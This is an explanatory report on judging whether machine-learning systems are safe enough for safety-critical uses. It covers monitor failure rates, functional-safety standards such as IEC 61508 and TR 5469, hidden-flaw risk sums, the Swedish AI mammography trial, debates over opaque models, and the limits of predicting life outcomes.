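### A monitor that misses one error in 100

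Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1% of those errors. The rate at which the whole system fails is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

or once in a million hours. This is why safeguards are so attractive: two mediocre parts make one fairly good system.

The result is right only if the monitor misses 1% of the errors that the model actually makes. Engineers usually measure a monitor on faults they have planted, and then assume that the same figure applies in use. It won't apply if the same inputs defeat both parts. Low sun, for instance, may dazzle a camera that supplies both the model and the monitor. Let c be the share of the model's dangerous errors that happen on inputs where the monitor is useless, and suppose that it misses 1% of the rest. The failure rate per hour becomes

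1/10,000 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.01]

| Share of errors on inputs that defeat both (c) | Average time between system failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 hours |
| 1% | 503,000 hours |
| 5% | 168,000 hours |
| 20% | 48,000 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 hours |

If one error in 20 defeats both parts, the system fails at six times the rate given by the simple multiplication. Improving the same kind of monitor would help little. Cutting its ordinary miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would only raise the interval between failures from 168,000 hours to 196,000. A monitor with its own sensor, such as a radar that low sun does not affect, could help much more because it would reduce c, the share of errors that defeat both parts.

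Engineers cannot easily measure c by testing. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the model's real errors would require it to catch about 300 of them without a miss. If the model makes one error per 10,000 hours, that would take three million hours of operation, the same time as testing the whole system directly. The monitor saves time only because engineers can examine it separately. A short conventional program can be simple enough to check line by line, and they can stage thousands of hazards for it in a few weeks. But to multiply the two rates, they also need a good reason, based on how the parts work, to believe that the model and the monitor do not fail together. For example, the two might use different physical signals.

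Monitors also raise false alarms. If this one stops the machine needlessly once in 100 hours, staff will see 100 needless stops for every dangerous error, and they may want to switch the monitor off.

A safeguard gives no protection when it is switched off, whatever its calculated benefit. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies recount that the car's perception system kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had installed its own automatic braking system, but according to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), it had been disabled in favour of Uber's, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. This account does not establish whether Volvo's system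 would have saved her. But a rule that brakes for any solid object in the way does not have to classify the object, so changing classifications would not have delayed it.

### Where no safeguard is available

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A robot arm can stop, and a car can usually pull over, but a plane cannot cut its power in mid-air. Ladkin describes NASA flights in the early 2000s in which a neural network helped the pilot of a modified F-15 fighter keep control after some of the plane's control surfaces had stopped working. If the network failed at that moment, engineers could switch back to the conventional controller, but it was designed for an undamaged plane.

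In other systems, nothing can check the output without doing the whole job again. Suppose a network reads a scan and reports no tumour. A supervisor would not block that report, because it is always a permitted answer, and no simple program can find a tumour that the network missed. The hospital could have a radiologist read every scan as well, but it would then be relying on the radiologist, with the limits that the studies of radiology departments found.

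Fixed rules can contain only some of the pneumonia model's errors. They can block discharge for anyone with asthma or signs of sepsis, but they cannot guard against a dangerous pattern that nobody has noticed. There is also no perfectly safe fallback, because admitting every doubtful patient uses up beds and can itself do harm.

Errors in text written by a language model are even harder to contain. A conventional program can stop a discharge letter if its drug doses differ from the prescription record, but it cannot detect whether the letter leaves out the most important fact about the patient. A hospital could restrict the model to choosing from approved sentences, but would lose most of the flexibility it wanted. The National Academies judged that very large models of this kind fall short of safety standards, partly because their size makes it virtually impossible to trace an error to its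 cause.

### Two scales for deciding what is allowed

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how the AI relates to the safety function, the part of the system that must work to keep people safe, and by how far existing methods can assure the technology. The second scale has three classes. In Class I, developers can build and review the technology with existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no such methods are known. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

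The table gives the result for Classes II and III, with illustrative examples from a factory. Existing standards cover Class I at every level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A network decides when to stop a robot | Extra requirements | No known route |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | A network warns that a brake is wearing out | Extra requirements | No known route |
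| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the code for an emergency stop | Extra requirements | No known route |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests tests to engineers | Extra requirements | No known route |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network steers a cart, and its mistakes set off the emergency brake | Extra requirements | No known route |
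| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network moves an arm behind a light curtain | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A Class III model is therefore allowed only at level D. At every other level, training must also be finished before the system goes into use, so a model that keeps learning during use is limited to level D too.

On a plain reading, this rules out some designs that look safe. As an example of level C, TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The model with the monitor does this, and the figure of a million hours depends on the model erring only once in 10,000. If the model is Class III, there is no accepted way to justify that error rate. The light curtain avoids this problem because engineers can design it on the assumption that the arm might move dangerously at any moment, so they never have to estimate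 how often the network is wrong. A team that cannot assure its model should therefore aim for a safeguard that would be good enough even if the model were as bad as possible.

The line between Classes II and III is open to dispute, since a developer may accept extra testing that an independent assessor considers inadequate. Ladkin points out that a technical report contains no requirements, so the classification is only advice, although courts and other outsiders may still treat the report as a guide to good practice. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. Ladkin argues that this description does not fit every system. In the F-15, the learned part helped determine the commands to the control surfaces and kept adapting, so he concludes that the report's reasoning does not apply to such systems as it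 stands.

### What IEC 61508 does and does not forbid

When engineers say that safety standards forbid AI, they usually mean IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, from which many industries derive their own rules. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that work continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. The model with the monitor would reach SIL 1 on the simple calculation, but not if the monitor missed 20% of the model's errors.

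Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, includes a table of design techniques. According to *AI at work* (2021), the table gives no recommendation for or against using AI to correct errors at SIL 1. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI is "not recommended" at any higher level. In this standard, that phrase is a strong warning, but a team can still use the technique if it justifies the choice and the assessor agrees.

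The entry is also narrower than people often assume, because it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) traces the objection to software that reconfigures itself while it operates, which a pedestrian detector with fixed weights does not do. But the paper argues that learned software still cannot directly meet the standard, which expects developers to design behaviour and then verify it, because a network gets its behaviour from a finite set of examples. So a team that rejects a network under IEC 61508 should cite the standard's requirements for specification and verification rather than this entry, which may not apply to the network.

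The third edition will be more explicit. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard covers Class I software, but covers Class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs it. National committees finished voting on the edition on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

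TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469, and its first part contains requirements instead of advice. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes that part as covering both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that the third part, which will give worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026. A team with a Class II network may therefore find that the new IEC 61508 refers it to an unfinished specification. That would be a reason to wait, because the missing part is already being written.

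### Railways, machinery and road vehicles

European railways take the most restrictive approach of these three sectors. Their software standard, EN 50716, discourages learned software in safety functions, and a draft amendment of April 2026 would keep those provisions. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces the reasons. Railway developers break each requirement into smaller ones and trace them to particular components, which they cannot do with behaviour that comes from training data. The data probably don't represent every possible situation, so it is hard to show how much the tests have covered. The sector also lacks mature, widely accepted standards for checking such systems. The draft is much more permissive about using AI as a development tool, for example to write documents or choose test cases, provided that developers keep track of the versions they used.

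Guidance for machinery treats machines that use machine learning separately from safeguards that use it. ISO's 2021 report covers machine learning in machines that stay within specified limits, but not safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. It would cover a robot controlled by machine learning behind a conventional light curtain, but not a learned replacement for the curtain. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found the same omission in the standards under the European Machinery Directive. These standards prescribe a set of measures for each SIL, which the paper argues is impossible for machine learning. It proposes that each developer instead present a safety case explaining why the measures chosen are sufficient for that machine.

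The car industry has moved in that direction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, provides a framework for AI in vehicles and does not generally exclude learned components. According to ISO's summary, developers derive safety requirements, examine whether the data are complete, design the system to control failures, and collect evidence for an argument that the whole vehicle is safe. If they cannot make that argument, the use is unacceptable. This gives developers more freedom than the railway standard but depends more on the competence and independence of whoever judges the argument. The rules are still changing. In February 2026, ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026) listed proposals for two new parts of ISO/PAS 8800. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that in July a United Nations group was still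 reorganising its draft reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems.

The difference between trains and cars probably depends more on the alternatives to trained networks than on the networks themselves. Conventional signalling already keeps trains apart, so a railway gives up little by keeping learned software out of its safety functions. No hand-written rules recognise pedestrians in a busy street nearly as well as a trained network does, so a similar restriction on cars would rule out most automated driving.

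## Is the alternative to machine learning safer?

A railway can fall back on its conventional signals, but a hospital that rejects a pneumonia model goes back to relying on its doctors, who also send home some patients they should admit. If the model would have made fewer mistakes than the doctors, some patients will die because the hospital rejected it, although nobody will know which ones. The team therefore has to estimate the harm from rejecting the model as well as the harm from using it.

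### A sum for weighing a hidden flaw

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model prevents d deaths per patient, compared with doctors working alone. There is also a probability q that it hides a flaw, which would affect a share s of patients and raise their risk of death by e. The flaw's expected cost is q × s × e deaths per patient, so rejecting the model does less expected harm if

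q × s × e > d

Suppose the model prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients (d = 0.002), and the flaw affects one patient in 20 (s = 0.05) and raises their risk of death by ten percentage points (e = 0.1). Among 100,000 patients, the model prevents 200 deaths, and the flaw, if it exists, causes 500. The expected numbers of deaths prevented and caused are equal when q, the probability that the flaw exists, is 0.002 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.4. A team should expect rejecting the model to lead to 150 more deaths if it puts that probability at 10%, and 100 fewer if it puts it at 60%.

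The value of q is a judgement that depends on how thoroughly people have been able to search for flaws. A readable model is easier to search, which is an advantage that its AUC doesn't measure. Suppose 10% of patients die under present care, and the team suspects a flaw that affects one particular group, such as asthmatics. A trial with about 200 of these patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their death rate from 10% to 20%. Since they make up one patient in 20, the hospital would need to recruit about 8,000 patients altogether. If the team doesn't know which group to examine, it can only compare overall death rates, where the model's benefit offsets part of the harm and leaves a net rise of 3 deaths per 1,000. Detecting that rise would take about 160,000 patients in each arm.

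### What the sum leaves out

The sum gives an average but doesn't show how far the result might be from it. Suppose 100 hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, and q is at the break-even value of 0.4. If every hospital has its own model and the flaws arise independently, about 40 hospitals will have a flawed one. The gains and losses will nearly cancel, usually leaving the total change in deaths within 50 of zero. If all the hospitals buy the same model, there is a 60% chance of 200 fewer deaths and a 40% chance of 300 more. The average change is zero in both cases, but a health service could reasonably refuse the shared model because of the risk of 300 more deaths.

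One advantage of a shared model is that a single repair fixes it everywhere. Doctors can share errors too. The philosopher Alex John London gives the example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred to less drastic operations for breast cancer because of a theory that clinical trials later showed to be false.

A hospital that withdraws a model may not be able to go back to the way it worked before. Recht (2025) warns in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to mechanical rules can lose their expertise. If the hospital finds a flaw after the doctors who could manage without the model have retired, the alternative will be worse than it was when the hospital compared the two.

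The sum also does not account for who bears the risk. At a q of 0.1 the model is better overall, but a patient in the vulnerable group gains 0.002 and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For that patient the break-even q is only 0.02. The hospital can leave these patients' cases to doctors if it knows who they are. Otherwise it exposes them to a net expected loss that they cannot refuse.

Finally, the hospital can revisit its decision. Suppose q is 0.3 and the model would serve 100,000 patients a year for ten years. If the hospital adopts the model and never checks it, the expected saving is 50 lives a year, or 500 in all. If it first waits a year for a study that reveals whether the flaw exists, it can then use a sound model for nine years or drop a flawed one, and the expected saving is 0.7 × 200 × 9 = 1,260 lives. Waiting is much better here, even though adopting the model without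 a study would also save lives on average. But the gain comes from the study, so a hospital that waits without collecting evidence just loses a year. And if the hospital would learn just as much by using the model during that first year, it should start at once.

### How good is expert judgement?

The value of d depends on how well people do without the model. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people with predictions from simple statistics.

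The earliest study Recht found was from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Recht reports that of 68 men with at least 16 points, only one offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

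Burgess then compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Of the men they expected to keep to their parole, one psychiatrist was right about 85% and the other about 80%. Of the men they expected to violate it, they were right about 30% and 51%. The score was right about 86% and 51%, and it gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain. (About half of the men it marked as likely violators kept to their parole, so beating the psychiatrists did not make it a good reason to keep someone in prison.)

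Meehl kept collecting studies for the rest of his career, and others have since pooled them. In a meta-analysis from 2000 covering 136 predictions, mechanical methods beat experts by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and experts were clearly better in less than 6%. In another from 2006 covering 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured experts.

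Recht thinks the result is almost true by definition, given how researchers set up the contest. Experts and rules receive the same recorded data, choose among a few possible outcomes, and get a score for their average performance. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them die. A common way to score a prediction p is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the patient dies and p² if the patient survives. If r is the share who die, the average score for the group is

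r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

and the lowest possible value comes from setting p equal to r. Predicting 0.2 for everyone gives an average error of 0.16. A doctor who says 0.1 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, on the basis of hunches unrelated to the outcome, gets 0.17. To do well in this contest, one has to know past rates and apply them without wavering, and a formula never wavers.

The doctor can beat the formula by knowing something that the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Suppose that, in the group of 100, a doctor notices a sign that picks out ten of the patients who will die, and predicts the average rate for the remaining 90. The error falls to 0.09. Meehl accepted that experts can do this, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they say a case is different. Judging by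 the meta-analyses, they are not right often enough to beat the formula.

This helps a supplier of an opaque model less than it may seem. Burgess's score was a sum that anyone could check on paper, so its success supports points scores and interpretable models as much as neural networks. A hospital that cites Meehl to justify an opaque model should first compare the model with a score like Burgess's, because unaided judgement is easier to outperform.

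The contest also measures the accuracy of predictions, not what happens when people act on them. A model that had learned the asthma rule would have scored well in Meehl's contest and then harmed patients. Rules also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Many decisions don't fit the contest's format. Meehl considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, so his results support using a formula to predict who is likely to survive pneumonia at home, but not to decide what to do for a patient whose illness nobody recognises.

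### The Swedish breast screening trial

A randomised trial can show what happens when people act on a model's output. The largest test of an opaque model in this report is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

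Under standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. A radiologist still saw every woman's images, and the software's score determined who got a second reader.

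The researchers checked for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but the results were good evidence that detection had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the figures for the full trial were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

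Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women are better off, because some of the extra ones might never have caused trouble. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48). AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

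This is strong evidence that the AI did no serious harm overall, and fairly good evidence that it helped. The size of the benefit is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes a hopeful view, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help to show how large the benefit is.

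A trial like this removes much of the guesswork about q, because its result includes the effect of any flaw that harmed women during the trial. A flaw that affects few women could still go unnoticed. Suppose the network did badly on one woman in 20 and doubled her risk of an interval cancer. Each arm had about 2,650 such women, so the researchers would see roughly nine interval cancers among them instead of five, and chance could easily produce that difference.

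The results also come from version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The improvement is encouraging, but because the top score determines who gets a second reader, a clinic that installs the new version is running a slightly different programme from the one in the trial.

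Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way. They accepted a network that nobody can interpret, because researchers had compared it with radiologists' existing practice.

### Four standards for "safe enough"

Whether the regions were right depends partly on the standard they apply. A regulator could require a new system to be no worse than present practice, or to be clearly better. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A regulator could also set an absolute limit, such as the one failure per billion hours set for some aircraft equipment. The conclusion about interval cancers in the Swedish trial depends on which of these standards is applied.

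| Standard | What the evidence must show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than present practice | The rate is at most 20% higher than with two radiologists | Accept, since the upper bound is 18% higher |
| Clearly better | The rate is lower, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Not yet, since the data fit anything from 35% lower to 18% higher |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No further reduction is worth its cost | Depends on what other safeguards would add and cost |
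| Absolute limit (an invented 1 per 1,000 women) | The rate is below the limit | Reject, since the rate is 1.55 |

The researchers had set the 20% margin in their protocol. This matters because a team that chooses its standard after seeing the results can usually find one that its model passes. The margin is fairly generous, since it would allow up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists are scarce, so a health service might accept that possibility to save a large amount of their time. But it should not do so repeatedly, because if each new system is allowed to be 20% worse than the one before, the fourth could be twice as bad as the original.

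Asking for a clear improvement makes sense when people worry about flaws that a trial could miss. In the invented pneumonia example, a team that puts q at 0.1 needs the model to prevent at least half a death per 1,000 patients just to offset the expected harm from the flaw. A system can show a clear improvement on one outcome but not another. AI-supported screening was clearly better at catching cancers (the chance of so large a difference arising by luck was about 3%), but not clearly better at preventing interval cancers. Waymo's cars show a clear improvement on serious injuries but not yet on deaths.

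A two-way comparison ignores options that matter under the British standard. For example, a clinic could use the software's marks and still have two radiologists read every mammogram. If this prevented one more interval cancer per 10,000 women and cost €10 per woman, each cancer prevented would cost €100,000. The regulator would have to decide whether that is grossly disproportionate. If it isn't, the clinic should keep the second reader, even though the system already passes the weaker test.

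An absolute limit can backfire if a regulator applies it only to new technology. Standard screening had a rate of 1.76 per 1,000, which exceeds the hypothetical limit by more than the AI does. Rejecting the AI would therefore leave women with the method that had the higher rate. Such limits work best where the alternative already meets them, as railway signalling does, or where people can do without the activity.

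### Do doctors need to know why something works?

All four standards concern results. London argues that opacity shouldn't count against a model whose results are good, though some people think it should. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he says it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. In his view, medicine knows too little about causes to insist on explanations, and false explanations, such as the theory behind radical mastectomy, have harmed patients. He would judge a treatment by whether someone has carefully tested it. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they benefit patients enough to make up for their lower accuracy.

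He also argues that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needed care. He would allow each model only the uses people have tested it for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is more common when people find the algorithm opaque. In an invented example, an opaque model detects 90 of 100 dangerous cases and doctors act on 70% of its warnings, while a readable model detects 80 and doctors act on 90%. The opaque model leads to treatment for 63 patients and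 the readable one for 72. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be a lethal prejudice, though they don't want to ban opaque models.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London wants trials that compare a model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and their results would reflect the effects of the doctors' reluctance. The Swedish trial did this for radiologists. Where no such trial exists, the reply from Hatherley and colleagues is a good reason not to treat a higher AUC as proof of benefit.

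The evidence for a model goes out of date much faster than the evidence for a drug like aspirin, because the model changes whenever its supplier retrains it, while the aspirin molecule stays the same. This weakens the comparison with drugs, though neither side dwells on it.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

People are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite research showing that people are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent plausible reasons afterwards. Judges may settle on an outcome first and search for a precedent later, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if society accepts this from judges, it shouldn't demand that a machine reveal its inner workings. The transparency required should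 depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

Zerilli and colleagues would accept, from both people and machines, the kind of reason that people give each other in everyday life. A friend who stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house has explained herself well enough without describing her brain activity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. A machine's equivalent might be a statement that an insurance quote would have been lower if the customer had driven less at night. Zerilli and colleagues do allow a stricter standard for machines that become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

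*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives two reasons for holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people. The first is that explaining a decision by what the system "believed" can leave out the fault that matters. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after its control software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not have told them this. The second reason is that engineers can change a design in a way that nobody can change a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control brings a greater responsibility to look inside.

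This argument is convincing for the aircraft, which ran on software that engineers had written by hand. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because someone who looks inside may find nothing that corresponds to a faulty sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh call their stricter standard a default and accept that other considerations could override it, such as the loss of a breakthrough that only an opaque model could provide.

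They also argue that some networks have no reasons that could be reported. If a network recognises dogs from a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, saying that it "believes" something about dogs would be making up a story, so the comparison with human reasons fails for that network.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) adds that the reasons people give for their decisions can become true after they state them. In one series of experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice and defended the face they had rejected. When they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. Similarly, a manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will tend to apply that rule to the next one, partly because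 colleagues will criticise her if she doesn't. A separate program that explains a neural network's output has no such effect on the network. This difference is real, but it helps the next applicant more than the one the manager rejected for some other reason. Peters knew of no experiment comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict future decisions.

*Against the double standard argument in AI ethics* (Hill, 2024) gives the most useful reply for a team making this choice. Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines, but says that human opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and fairly safe. People have long lived with each other's hidden motives and know roughly what to expect, including how people discriminate, but a new model may discriminate in a way nobody has seen before or thought to check. Hill says he would be just as wary of a new kind of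 human whose hidden thinking varied and changed as quickly as AI's does.

Hill is saying, in terms of the sum, that q is higher for a new model than for a doctor. That would justify asking for more evidence about the model, even for someone with no prejudice against machines. The extra demand should also shrink as one version of the model builds up a record in one place, and return when the supplier replaces it.

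None of this addresses the duty to the person affected. Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them a certain kind of consideration, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty. They treat the violation as a weighty reason against opaque systems, so other reasons could still outweigh it. This reason seems to weigh little in breast screening, because a radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests can show her the place on the image that caused concern. It weighs far more for a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain, even if such scores are right more often than judges.

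## Which concerns survive attempts at repair

A team that finds a serious fault in a model should ask whether a proper attempt at repair would fix it. Rejecting the model for good would be wasteful if engineers could fix the fault in six months.

A concern is persistent if it remains after the team has tried repairs aimed at its cause, or if no available repair could address that cause. To check this, the team writes down the fault, its suspected cause, a repair that acts on the cause, and the result that would count as success. It then makes the repair and tests the model on cases not used in the repair, because a repair can work on old cases and fail on new ones. If one repair fails, the concern counts as persistent only if the team also has a reason to think that other repairs would fail.

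### What a better model can and can't fix

| Fault | What might cure it | Would a better model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More cases | Yes, once it has them |
| Poor tuning | A new threshold or another round of training | Yes |
| Narrow coverage | Cases from the missing places or groups | Yes, once it has them |
| The recorded outcome is not the one the decision needs | Recording a different outcome | No |
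| The outcome is barely predictable | New kinds of facts, or a shorter forecast | No |
| Nobody observes the truth for some people | Checks on a random sample | No |
| Using the model changes the people it predicts | Repeated trials of the whole service | No |

The first three repairs can be expensive, but the team knows how to make them. The other four require changing what the organisation records, decides or tries out, which the people who build the model usually can't do.

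Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express part of this distinction as a formula:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose 100 children have identical records at age nine. By 15, half have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. The best single prediction is 3, which is wrong by 1 for every child, so the irreducible squared error is 1. A badly trained model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. More cases or a better algorithm could remove the 0.25, but only new facts that distinguish the children could reduce the remaining 1.

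"Get more data" can mean adding cases, adding facts about each case, or both. Adding facts without adding cases can make the predictions worse. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so each added question makes it harder to learn from a fixed number of children.

### Questions to ask before building

A team can find many of the deeper faults before anyone fits a model. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, sketch questions for this purpose. They borrow validity from the social sciences and call a model valid if it predicts what its designers intend. They put validity before fairness because it is hard to tell whether a model treats people fairly if it is predicting the wrong thing.

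The main example is a child welfare hotline. A neighbour or teacher reports that a child may be in danger, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The agency wants a model to help with that decision.

The team first decides what it would ask an oracle that knows the future. Here it would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year if nobody investigates. The team then looks for the closest outcome in its records. One candidate is whether somebody calls the hotline about the child again within six months. The agency knows this for every child, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. Another candidate is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years, but the agency normally learns this only for families it investigates.

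The decision can also change the outcome, which is how the asthma error arose. If an investigation leads to support that keeps a child safe, the records show a family with no further trouble. A model fitted to those records may produce recommendations against investigating similar families, even though the support helps them most.

Next the team asks whether each feature has a plausible connection with the outcome. An earlier finding of neglect has one, and so does regular care by a grandmother. Coston and colleagues contrast these features with photographs of faces used to predict criminality, which have no such connection.

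Finally, the team compares the training cases with future ones. In the example, the records run from 2015 to 2020, but a new rule in 2019 required teachers and sports coaches to report their suspicions. Most of the records therefore predate the calls that the rule prompted.

The new rule is a problem of coverage, which the team can fix by collecting calls made since 2019. The missing outcomes are harder. Statistical methods can estimate them if the agency recorded everything that influenced both the call worker's decision and the child's safety, or if something close to chance affected who was investigated, such as calls being assigned at random to strict and lenient workers. But no method can measure harm from phone call records alone. Researchers who studied a real tool of this kind in Allegheny County found that children with high scores were more likely to go to hospital with injuries.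 That makes the tool's target more credible, although hospital records cover only some kinds of harm.

Coston and colleagues admit that no project achieves a perfect match, and their questions don't determine how large a mismatch is acceptable. They also hadn't yet tested the questions with working teams. Still, a few meetings to answer the questions would cost far less than building a model and then finding that the agency never recorded the outcome it needed.

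### How predictable are people's lives?

A team may have good answers to all these questions and still be unable to predict the outcome. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that ended in 2017. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a child born around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff.

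Teams trying to predict children's grades at age 15 received 12,942 facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. The organisers then scored the models on other children, on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best score for grades was 0.19, and the other five outcomes the teams tried to predict were also hard to predict. The best models were only slightly better than a simple baseline with four variables.

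With a score of 0.19, the best model still has 81% of the squared error that comes from predicting the average for everyone, so its typical error is only 10% smaller. If predicting the average were typically off by 0.7 of a grade point, the best model would be off by 0.63.

Poor technique is unlikely to explain the prediction errors. Salganik and colleagues found that the 160 teams used very different methods but mostly failed on the same families, and that the size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the method.

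To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, favouring those whose children's grades were far from the best model's prediction. One girl's father had died after the last survey the models could use, and her mother had become depressed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75, because for one term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at the age of nine could have recorded either event. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. A survey could have asked about the neighbour, but the interviewers found no short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions for many children.

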